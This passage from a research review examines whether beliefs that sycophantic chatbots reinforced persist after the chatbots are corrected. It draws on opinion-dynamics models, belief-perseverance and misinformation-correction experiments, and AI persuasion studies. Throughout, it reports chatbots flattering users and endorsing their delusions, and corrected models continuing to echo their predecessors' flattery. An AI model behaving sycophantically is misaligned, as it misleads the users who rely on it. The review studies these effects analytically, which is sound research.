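Old conversations may also be a source of echo. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a feedback model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered severe delusional episodes. They estimated that the chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion roughly tripled the odds, on average, that it would endorse one again, and raised the odds that the user would by nearly half. This was not an experiment, so something else could have driven both sides of the conversation, but it suggests that a chatbot keeps a delusion going partly by staying consistent with what it has already written.

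When a corrected model resumes an old conversation, its predecessor's flattering replies appear as if the new model had written them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in December 2025 that three new models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than an earlier one in simulated conversations. When the company had them continue real conversations begun by older models, they changed course appropriately only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for being sycophantic, so some of them may have needed little correction. Still, a user who stays in the same long conversation may get much less correction than one who starts a new one.

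The logs also contain limited evidence on whether conviction fades by itself. Mehta and colleagues estimate that the influence of a user's own delusional message on their later ones halves every 2.4 messages they send, which looks like the natural decay that Ghosh and colleagues assume. But they labelled only what people wrote, and someone can stop mentioning a belief and still hold it, as the perfect reasoner does after losing interest in the question. What happened to people who left a delusional spiral is better evidence.

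The remaining assumption is that nobody else reinforces the belief in the chatbot's place. A user can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, join an online group that shares the belief, or persuade the people around them. In Konigsberg's simulations, a trusting listener's beliefs shifted by about 10% after ten rounds of conversation with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot. If friends and online acquaintances together supply a gain of 1.5, the user with no natural leaning stays 84% sure of the false view even when the chatbot supplies none. Those people's beliefs would in turn depend on the user's, which a model of one person can't represent.

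## In theory, can a population stay stuck after the cause is removed?

Whether people keep one another convinced after a company corrects its chatbot depends on how they influence each other, and modellers make very different assumptions about this. In some models, the population's beliefs always return to what they would have been without the flattery, though this may take a long time. In others, the shift can be permanent. Nobody has fitted any of these models to people who used a sycophantic AI, so researchers can use them to work out which conditions would make a shift permanent, but not whether those conditions hold.

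### People and an AI that learn from each other

In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how well a drug works. At every step, each person makes their own noisy observation. An AI combines everyone's current opinions into one answer, which people then use as independent information to update their opinions. Because the answer already contains their own opinions, they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident opinions, and people count the evidence yet again.

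The model measures confidence as a weight of evidence, which rises by the same amount with every observation. Let *p*ₜ be the weight of a person's own observations up to step *t*, and *q*ₜ the total weight behind their opinion, including whatever they took from others. The update rule is

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + *W* *q*ₜ.

*W* is a table of trust weights, one for each pair of members. In the simplest case, *N* − 1 people talk to one AI and not to each other. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. Passing from the people to the AI and back takes two steps and multiplies an opinion's weight by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the gain per step is √((*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂).

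Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product is above 1, the group never settles on the truth, however many observations people make. The double-counted weight grows exponentially while people's own evidence grows only linearly, so chance errors in the earliest observations dominate permanently. If the product is 1 or less, the group always reaches the truth eventually. With 100 people, trust weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. Larger groups don't automatically exceed 1, because people give each member of a crowd less weight. For example, a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

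The researchers also built a version out of language models, in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to the agents' beliefs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers never removed the authority, so the simulation can't show whether the original range of opinion would have returned.

### How long this kind of lock-in would last

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their theorem assumes that the loop keeps running. Their proof also covers trust weights that change over time, but only if the gain stays above 1. They don't work out what a correction would do, so the calculations below apply their update rule to that case.

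Suppose the gain per step is *g* for *T* steps, and a correction then lowers it to *g*′, which is below 1. The exposure multiplied the double-counted weight by about *g* to the power *T*. Every step after the correction multiplies it by *g*′, so it shrinks geometrically. It is back to its starting size after roughly

*T* × ln *g* / ln(1/*g*′)

steps. In the table, 100 people give the AI's answer a weight of 0.11. The AI at first gives each of them the same weight, which makes the gain 1.1.

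| Weight the AI gives each person after the correction | Gain per step | Time for the double-counted weight to shrink away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (no correction) | 1.1 | never |
| 0.089 | 0.99 | 9.5 times the length of exposure |
| 0.074 | 0.9 | 0.9 times the length of exposure |
| 0.023 | 0.5 | 0.14 times the length of exposure |
| 0 | 0 | two steps |

After a year of exposure, a correction that lowered the gain to 0.9 would take about 11 months to work, and one that lowered it to 0.99 would take more than nine years. Opinions could improve sooner, because new observations can outweigh the old error before it fades. With 50 steps of exposure and a correction to 0.99, the old error would make up only about a tenth of the total weight after 200 steps, although the formula gives a recovery time of 474 steps.

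In this model, once the gain is below 1, the group ends up at the truth whatever it believed before, so the threshold does not produce hysteresis. The group's history affects only the recovery time, which is proportional to the length of exposure. Halving the exposure would therefore halve the recovery time.

This fast recovery depends on the assumption that people keep a separate tally of their own observations. At each step, everyone in the model rebuilds their opinion from that tally and whatever the AI now tells them, so the AI's earlier claims stop affecting that opinion once it stops repeating them. Real people may not be able to separate the two sources. Someone who has discussed a drug with a chatbot for months may no longer know which of their reasons came from the chatbot and which from their own experience.

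Suppose instead that each person keeps a single running opinion and absorbs the AI's answers into it. Fixing the AI then doesn't remove the false certainty they already have, and new observations can only dilute it. If a person starts with as much confidence as one observation justifies, and double counting adds 10% at every step, after 50 steps they have as much confidence as 117 observations would justify (ignoring the evidence they gather in the meantime). Even if the AI then stops feeding opinions back altogether, they need 117 new observations to halve the error.

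After 100 steps of exposure, they would need about 13,800 steps to recover, or nearly 38 years at one observation a day. People with separate tallies would recover in two steps. This is still slow recovery, because the evidence eventually corrects their beliefs.

The model is also only partly about sycophancy, because its AI gives everyone the same answer. A company could stop its chatbot from flattering people but still train it on their opinions, which would leave λ₁ largely unchanged.

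### When disagreement replaces its original cause

People in that model influence each other only through the AI. *Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies direct influence between people. Its model has 100 simulated legislators in two parties of 50. Each legislator holds positions on 10 issues, ranging from −1 (extreme opposition) to +1 (extreme support). The starting positions are random, so the parties don't differ at first. At each step, one legislator meets another and moves closer to or further from the other's positions.

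Which way they move depends on how distant the two are:

*D* = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance).

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. Issue distance runs from 0, if two legislators agree on everything, to 1, if they disagree as much as possible. The weight β is the strength of party identity. A legislator moves closer with probability 1/(1 + exp(10(*D* − (1 − α)))), where α measures intolerance. Legislators therefore tend to move toward similar colleagues and away from different ones.

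Macy and colleagues compared what happens as the strength of party identity (β) increases with what happens as it decreases again. As β rose, the parties abruptly split at a certain value and took opposing sides on the issues. When β fell again, with intolerance at 0.1, the parties reunited only once it was far below the value at which they had split. With intolerance at 0.3, they never reunited, even when β reached zero and legislators ignored party.

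The formula for distance explains the difference. Two members of opposite parties who agree on every issue are at a distance of β, so nothing would divide them if party stopped mattering. Once they hold opposite extremes on every issue, their distance is β + (1 − β), which is 1 for any β. Party identity first pushed them apart, but their disagreements are now enough to keep them apart.

Whether polarized legislators can move closer together again depends on how tolerant they are. For two legislators close to the maximum distance apart, the formula gives about a 27% chance of moving closer at an intolerance of 0.1, but only 5% at 0.3.

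Flattery could play the same role as party identity. Suppose chatbots encourage two sisters in opposite views on immigration until each finds the other's opinion offensive. Fixing the chatbots ends this encouragement, but the sisters still disagree, and each new argument may drive them further apart.

Macy and colleagues also tested whether a common threat, such as a pandemic, could reunite a divided simulated legislature. They added an issue on which everyone initially agreed. The agreement spread to other issues if legislators gave the new one enough weight, but if they gave it too little, the old divisions spread to it. At weights in between, runs with identical settings could end either way. A public campaign to repair the effects of AI sycophancy might fail for the same reason, if people divided over it along existing lines.

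The model describes a legislature or another small group in which anyone may meet anyone else. Macy and colleagues don't claim that it predicts real behaviour, and caution that voters may not have the same tipping points. The model's most pessimistic result also relies on repulsion, in which people move away from the views of those they disagree with. If people merely ignored those they disagreed with, meetings between the two sides would not push them further apart.

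### Belief traps

A belief can also sustain itself within one person. *Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this, starting from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Believing a claim more strongly makes the evidence for it look better, which in turn strengthens the belief. The paper cites experiments in which people made a preliminary judgment about the average of a series of numbers, then gave less weight to the numbers they saw afterwards, especially when those contradicted their first judgment.

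If this feedback is weak, belief follows the evidence smoothly. If it is strong, there are two tipping points: a person who rejects a claim will accept it only when the evidence for it is strong, and will then give it up only when the evidence against it is strong. With mixed evidence, they could stay on either side, depending on what they believed before.

The trap exists only if the loop has a gain above 1. The gain is the maximum rate at which belief rises with perceived evidence, multiplied by the rate at which perceived evidence rises with belief. Black-and-white thinking increases the first rate, because a small change in the evidence can take someone from complete disbelief to complete belief. A stronger confirmation bias increases the second.

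This weakens the most hopeful result from Ghosh and colleagues' single-user model, that belief always recovers once the chatbot's echo is zero. The user in that model has no confirmation bias. If a real user's own bias supplies a gain above 1, flattery could push their belief past the upper tipping point, and they would then interpret the balanced evidence they see after the correction as support for that belief.

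Scheffer and colleagues describe a similar loop between people. Holding a minority belief brings social disapproval, which grows as more of one's friends join the majority. The loop also works in reverse, because once enough people have abandoned a belief, being among the last to hold it becomes awkward. A population in this kind of trap might show no improvement for years and then recover quickly. But the account consists of diagrams and a review of other people's research, with no measured values for the gain, so we can't tell from it how many beliefs are traps.

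### Simulations that take the influence away

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, directly tested removing the cause, but the 200 "people" in their simulation were language models. Each had a profile based on a real Reddit user, including that user's initial stance and how much it had varied. The simulated people discussed abortion for 50 rounds. The researchers added 80 AI agents that always argued for the minority side, and removed them after 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

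The later the agents left, the more of the shift remained. If they left after round 10, the minority side finished only 1 percentage point larger than it did without them. If they left after round 20, part of the shift remained, and if they left after round 30, the difference was 5.5 points. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a shift becomes self-sustaining after enough exposure. They describe the round-30 result as statistically equivalent to keeping the agents in for all 50 rounds. But they report a shift of 12.5 points when the agents stayed, so more than half of that shift seems to have been missing when the agents left after round 30.

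A simpler possible explanation for the pattern is that the shift had less time to fade after later withdrawals. All the runs ended at round 50, which left 40 rounds after the earliest withdrawal and only 20 after the latest. Suppose the shift was 5 points at round 10 and 12.5 points at round 30, and halved every 17 rounds once the agents were withdrawn. It would then have been about 1 point and 5.5 points at the end, as He and colleagues found, and would have disappeared if the discussion had gone on long enough. However, they say that opinion returned rapidly towards normal after the earliest withdrawal, which fits their own explanation better. A longer simulation would show whether the remaining shift fades.

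*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of hysteresis, again among language models. The researchers repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it what all the others currently thought, and asked which of two positions it supported. They then added agents that never changed their position, and later removed them.

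When the choice was between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and it stayed changed after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group went back to its original opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Each one saw a majority and joined it, which preserved the majority for the next agent.

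Two numbers predict which of these outcomes will occur. If *m* is the majority's lead, from −1 (everyone supports the second position) to +1 (everyone supports the first), an agent chooses the first position with probability

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here β is the strength of conformity, not of party identity, and *h* is the agent's own bias. A group can remain on a side it would not otherwise have chosen only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough. At a β of 2, for example, the bias must be weaker than about 0.27, on a scale where a unanimous majority counts as 1. More than 60% of about 100 pairs of positions met these conditions with Google's Gemma 3 27B model, and 30% did with ChatGPT.

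*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents can hold on to an implausible claim as firmly as a plausible one. Agents running on a Mistral model needed more pressure to adopt an implausible claim, but once all of them had adopted it, they kept it after the pressure ended. If people behave similarly, the claims that depend most on flattery to spread would show the most hysteresis, because a population would have believed the plausible ones without it.

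These simulations show that a group can stay stuck even if none of its members has a lasting conviction. They don't show how likely this is among people, who may conform less than language models and who rarely see a complete count of what everyone else thinks. The added agents also all argued for one side, which a sycophantic chatbot would not do.

### What kind of social influence makes a shift permanent

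Contact with other people is not enough by itself to keep a population stuck after chatbots stop flattering it. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends a single-user model to a social network, in which each person's belief also moves towards the beliefs of their contacts. The population can stay stuck in a false belief for as long as the flattery continues. The paper doesn't model switching the flattery off, but its equations imply that everyone would then recover. People who share a belief don't pull each other in any direction, so they would all drift back together, just as a single user would.

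For a shift to outlast its cause, people have to strengthen each other's beliefs, not just average them. Qian and Asllani (2025), in *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception*, model a new opinion that people pick up from others and drop at a rate γ. If *x* is the share of the population that holds it, then in one version of their model

d*x*/d*t* = (β − γ)*x* + β(α − 1)*x*² − αβ*x*³.

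In this equation, β is the rate at which people pick up the opinion, and α measures how much faster its holders' influence grows than their numbers. When α is 0, doubling the number of holders doubles their influence. Qian and Asllani found that the opinion rises and falls smoothly when α is 1 or less. When α is above 1, the opinion spreads suddenly and then persists under conditions in which it could not have become established.

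Suppose people normally drop a mistaken opinion at a rate of 1.2, and flattery slows this to 0.9. With β set to 1, the equation gives the following shares.

| Influence between people | Never exposed | During the flattery | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers (α = 0) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Strongly reinforcing (α = 4) | 0% | 78% | 68% |

In the second row, the rate at which people drop the opinion has returned to normal, but two-thirds of the population still hold it and would continue to hold it indefinitely. The opinion would die out only if that rate rose above 1.56, which is 30% faster than normal. The tipping point is at about 7% of the population, so the opinion would have died out if the company had fixed its chatbot before it spread that far.

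People's choice of company could strengthen such a loop. Scheffer and colleagues note that people seek out others who share their views, and then grow more alike. Someone whose friends all hold an opinion feels the same reinforcement as if the whole population held it. A close-knit group could therefore stay convinced after the opinion had disappeared everywhere else, and this would appear in a national poll as partial recovery.

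Whether a population stays stuck also depends on how large a majority people need before they conform. Nowak and Sznajd-Weron (2020), in *In search for the social hysteresis*, simulated people who sometimes choose between two opinions at random, and otherwise adopt one only if a large enough share of their contacts hold it. They found no hysteresis, meaning that the population's history didn't affect where it ended up, when a simple majority was enough. With higher thresholds hysteresis could appear, and it occurred under a wider range of conditions when each person had more contacts. With a realistic 5 to 150 contacts, that range was widest when people needed between 65% and 85% of them to agree. But if people made enough of their choices at random, no majority could last and the population's history stopped mattering.

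Variety among people can have a similar effect. In *Diversity mitigates polarization and consensus in opinion dynamics*, Pradhan and Ujjwal (2025) simulated 500 people who attract each other when their opinions are close and repel each other when they are far apart. The more people differed in the strength and direction of their convictions, the smaller the hysteresis. Diverse populations also never agreed as completely as less diverse ones.

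Independent evidence is the most direct remedy because it reaches people without passing through the loop. In Ghosh and colleagues' network model, a small number of well-connected people who learned the truth and ignored their contacts' opinions could correct the population's false belief even while the chatbots were still flattering everyone. If these well-connected people started out with the false belief, a few who learned quickly helped more than a larger number who learned slowly. All of them would have to get their information from somewhere other than the chatbots.

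## Do beliefs survive when their source is shown to be unreliable?

Independent evidence helps less if people hold on to what an unreliable source taught them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by giving people false information, admitting that it was false, and then asking what they believe. These experiments are more like the notice to past users that the US Attorneys General demanded than like OpenAI's rollback.

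### Invented test scores

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, a new kind of test. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured sensitivity to other people. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers.

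The researchers then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their ability, and their likely performance on a retest, higher than those given low scores did. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the admission also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

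Participants' false beliefs about themselves generally disappeared when the researchers gave a fuller admission that also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. A notice telling chatbot users that the model was sycophantic might therefore work better if it also described this process.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) proposed in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that beliefs can persist because people find explanations for them. Someone who thinks they did well on the test might explain it by being a good listener. That explanation doesn't depend on the score, so it still seems to support the belief after the score turns out to be meaningless.

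They tested this idea on Stanford students. In the first experiment, 60 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read that the successful one preferred taking risks, and the other half read that he preferred caution. All 60 wrote an explanation of the pattern, and 40 then learned that the researchers had made up the cases. Another ten students read no cases, so their answers show what the others would probably have believed without the false evidence.

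Everyone then predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. Students who had read no cases thought successful firefighters would choose it more often, by 19 percentage points. Students who had read about a successful risk-taker put the difference at 42 points if they still trusted the evidence and 32 if they knew it was invented. For those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter, the figures were −11 and −6. Learning that the evidence was invented moved both groups towards the estimate of students who had read no cases, but neither group reached it. The two groups' average was then 13, fairly close to 19, but only because their remaining errors were in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out.

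In the second experiment, only some of the students wrote an explanation. The table shows the differences they predicted, in percentage points.

| What students knew and did | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious firefighter | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the evidence, wrote no explanation | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the truth | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
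| Learned the truth, wrote no explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap shrank by more than half among students who had not written an explanation, but by only about a sixth among those who had. These fractions are rough because each figure comes from ten students. The study also had no group that wrote an explanation and went on trusting the evidence, so writing might have strengthened the belief to begin with, as well as making it harder to remove.

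Keeping some of the belief can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that a fictional case can draw someone's attention to a real cause or remind them of genuine evidence. But the two groups of students held opposite beliefs about the same question, so at least one group must have been wrong.

A sycophantic chatbot helps its users build this kind of explanation. It may have told the investor in the friend's restaurant that the street is busy, which is still true after the company admits that the chatbot flatters everyone. The experiments can't show whether a chatbot's explanation lasts as long as one that people work out themselves. The chatbot's might be more persuasive because it is better written, or easier to forget because the user put no effort into it.

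### The warehouse fire

A retracted claim can also affect people's reasoning when they have no personal stake in the subject. The best-known demonstration is a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, which Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe and repeat in French in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*. Participants read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet where the fire may have started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one, from a police investigator, said that the closet was empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty.

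In the French version, 44 people answered six questions about the fire by dividing ten points among four possible answers to each. One of the four always fitted the paint and gas. People who had read the false claim and its correction gave those answers 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group and 15 if the points had been divided evenly. The two groups remembered the text about equally well, so poorer overall memory of the story doesn't explain the difference.

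This is the continued influence effect. Laurent and colleagues found it less than half as large as in the original experiment (0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52), though with so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. Because nobody read the false claim without its correction, the experiment can't show how much of the claim's influence the correction removed.

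Laurent and colleagues also discuss experiments from 2019 in which Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers changed the control group's text to say that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. The two groups then referred to the paint and gas equally often. Either the correction had worked completely, or just mentioning the paint and gas was enough to make people think of them.

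If the second explanation were right, a company would have to worry about repeating its chatbot's bad advice when withdrawing it. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) provide some reassurance. They showed people a video of a theft and then misled some of them with leading questions, for example by implying that the thief had taken a camera when he had taken a wallet. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some people still gave the false answer. In a second study, with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the effect. A company that stores its users' conversations could in principle be that specific, at least about factual errors.

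### Why a retracted claim still has influence

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. The first is that people build a mental model of what happened, and the correction leaves a gap in it. Without the paint and gas, nothing explains why the fire was so fierce, so people keep using an explanation they know is doubtful. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies a replacement, such as evidence of arson.

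The second explanation is that people store both the false claim and its correction in memory. A question about the fire brings the claim to mind automatically, but the correction may take effort to recall. If so, repeating the correction and giving timely reminders of it would be more useful than offering a replacement.

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well. This seems to count against the memory explanation, though not decisively, because a person can recall the correction when a researcher asks about it and still not think of it while working out what caused the fire. In the same study, a detailed advance warning about continued influence reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

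The two explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different problem with a notice about sycophancy. "Our model was too agreeable" explains why the chatbot praised the restaurant, but it doesn't give the investor a new estimate of whether the restaurant will succeed. An investor who finds the notice convincing also may not think of it a month later, when the friend asks for the money.

### How far corrections move beliefs

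*Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) combined 52 results from experiments with 6,878 people. Misinformation moved beliefs by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, and corrections moved them back by 1.1 to 1.3. People who had read a correction were still 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations away from those who had never read the misinformation, so roughly a third of the original shift remained. The three figures don't add up exactly because they come from different comparisons. More of the shift remained when people had come up with reasons for the false claim, which fits the firefighter experiments.

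Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, found a much smaller remaining effect across 32 studies with 6,527 people. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations, and was only just distinguishable from zero. Both analyses found that misinformation still had some effect after it was corrected, but their estimates differ too much for either to be reliable for a new case.

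Corrections may also work less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and rejecting misinformation that researchers had invented. The correlation was only 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation and 0.15 for political claims. People have often believed a real claim for years and heard it from friends, while participants first heard of the warehouse a few minutes before the correction.

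Debunking can partly correct a false belief and still appear to have failed. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful. The analysis had counted people's movement away from a false belief as positive and whatever remained of the belief as negative, then averaged the two. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds they still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect. Simmons separated the two measures and found a correction of 0.48 standard deviations and a remaining belief of 0.39.

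Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had never suggested corrections had no effect, and put the average correction at 0.39. They had combined the two measures partly because selective publication seemed to affect both. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail, and researchers who study persistence may not publish cases in which little persisted. If so, published studies exaggerate both how well corrections work and how much belief remains afterward. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, as the size of the effect, because the experiments behind them are too different.

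The meta-analyses are more useful as a guide to what makes corrections work. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when people had heard the claim repeatedly, had heard it from a credible source or had believed it for some time before the correction. A company that withdrew its own chatbot's advice would have the advantage of being the source. But a user who had trusted the chatbot for a year would have heard its claims repeatedly, from a source they considered credible, long before the correction.

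The corrector's reputation also matters. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports a preregistered experiment in which people were more inclined to believe a correction from someone with expertise and integrity. An AI company might have the expertise, but admitting that its product flattered people could make it look either more or less honest.

### How long corrections last

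Even a successful correction can wear off. During the COVID-19 pandemic, John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues randomly gave people either fact-checks of false claims about the virus or unrelated articles (Munk School, *Fact checks work best on loop*). They compared the two groups' beliefs over time. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, especially among the most misinformed people, but the improvement didn't last. Nyhan says that without repeated debunking, people tend to drift back towards their earlier beliefs (Dartmouth, *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters*, 2022).

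Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, found much the same in two experiments with 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect disappeared within two weeks. Simple reminders about accuracy made the effect last longer. A summary from the research group (2026) suggests that people stop thinking of the correction when they need it, though they haven't necessarily forgotten it, as the memory explanation would predict.

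Some corrections last longer. *Do Corrective Effects Last?* describes an experiment on beliefs about immigration in the United States, in which the effects of accurate information were still detectable after four weeks and lasted longer with repetition. The COVID-19 result may be unusually pessimistic, since Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* notes that a large volume of other news and misinformation could have overwhelmed the fact-checks.

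This matters for sycophancy because it affects what people will believe once the effect of a notice wears off. Suppose flattery has raised someone's confidence in a plan from 50 to 60 out of 100, and a notice lowers it to 53. Confidence will then climb back to 60 if people return to what they believed before the notice, or fall to 50 if they return to what they would have thought without the chatbot. In the pandemic, people could keep hearing false claims after reading a fact-check, which would push their belief in them back up. A corrected chatbot would no longer repeat its flattery, so a return to 60 is less likely unless the user's own reasons or other people sustain the belief.

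The drift back up could also be a sleeper effect, in which people discount a message when they learn that its source is unreliable but sometimes become more persuaded by it as time passes. One explanation is that people remember an argument for longer than they remember where it came from. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín) reviewed the experiments and found that the increase was larger when the arguments had made a strong impression and when people learned about the source after reading the message. The second condition would usually hold for past users of a sycophantic chatbot, who would be notified after they had read its arguments.

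### Do corrections make things worse?

For some years, many researchers worried that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken, which became known as the backfire effect. In 2010, Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim. If this effect were common, a notice about sycophancy could strengthen people's belief in whatever the chatbot had endorsed.

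Corrections do not seem to backfire often. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably backfired. The original result came from one political group and a small number of issues, so chance or the wording of the questions may have produced it. For a correction to backfire, people also have to think of new arguments against it, and most probably don't make that effort. The COVID-19 experiments are further evidence that backfire is uncommon, since the fact-checks often helped the most misinformed people most.

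Political falsehoods can survive for years even when corrections don't backfire, because corrections wear off, many people never see them, and politicians and media outlets keep repeating the claims. A company that notifies its users should therefore worry more that the notice won't have a lasting effect than that it will do harm.

### Attitudes that outlast the facts

People can accept that a claim was false and still feel differently because of it. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) ran three experiments in which people read a damaging claim about a politician and then a correction. They still thought worse of the politician, even when the correction came immediately and they believed it. Thorson calls this a belief echo and suggests that it can arise automatically, from a bad feeling that remains, or through deliberate reasoning, as when someone decides that a politician who attracts such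 accusations has probably done something wrong.

Belief echoes may be short-lived. Chae and colleagues looked for them over time and found none that lasted. But a survey with only factual questions would miss them. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that their sister lied to them about a family loan, they might accept the correction at once but still trust her a little less.

The effect of false praise doesn't always last once the praise is discredited. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler gave people false positive information about politicians, and when they discredited it, opinions of the politicians fell. They call this a "punishment effect" and suggest that people overestimated how much the praise had influenced them and corrected too far. If this applied to flattery, a notice might leave users less confident than they would have been without the chatbot. But people may be more willing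 to think less of a politician than of themselves, and the effect of false praise did persist in the suicide-note experiments.

### When there is no single fact to retract

Corrections usually move beliefs much of the way back, but seldom all the way. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of claims that someone could simply declare false, for instance by telling participants that a closet had been empty or that test scores were random. A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to tell someone that they were right to be angry with their sister, or that their novel is ready for publishers, and no one can simply declare those judgments false. The suicide-note experiments are the closest match because they concern people's views of themselves, but the researchers still had an invented score to withdraw.

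In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts did the most to raise certainty. If those facts are true, a company also can't retract them. It would have to supply the facts that the chatbot left out.

An opinion also affects a person's other beliefs, which can help to support it. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, surveyed 979 people four times over about a month about childhood vaccines or genetically modified food. People whose related beliefs conflicted were more likely to change them later, and the changes tended to reduce the conflict. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that they are too talented for their job. Over the following months, they may come to see their manager as jealous and their colleagues as dull. If the chatbot's praise then turns out to be worthless, these newer beliefs still fit together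 and make the original one look reasonable.

Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people to explain how the opposite of their belief could be true, which doesn't require a false fact. Someone who has quarreled with their sister, for example, could try to describe the quarrel as she would. This would address the explanation that sustains the belief, whereas a notice about the chatbot addresses only where that explanation came from.

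## What happens to beliefs after exposure to persuasive or flattering AI ends?

When a company corrects its chatbot without telling users, past users stop hearing the flattery. The closest evidence on what happens to their beliefs next comes from experiments in which people talked with an AI for a few minutes and researchers questioned them again weeks or months later. In most of these experiments, the AI argued for a position the researchers had picked and did not flatter anyone, but the results still show how long a belief can last after the conversation that produced it.

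### Months after the conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing political statements with an AI that tried to persuade them to take one side. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much of the persuasion remained months later. In three experiments, AI models and human persuaders, some of them champion debaters, argued for policy positions over text chat, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders'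 effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a fourth experiment, an AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The effects of arguments against conspiracy theories may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it with evidence tailored to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

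*Science* has since attached a warning to that study, which it published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public data. The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026 and still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

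| Study | What the AI did | Time since the conversation | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Argued for a political position | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Argued against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | An effect was still present |
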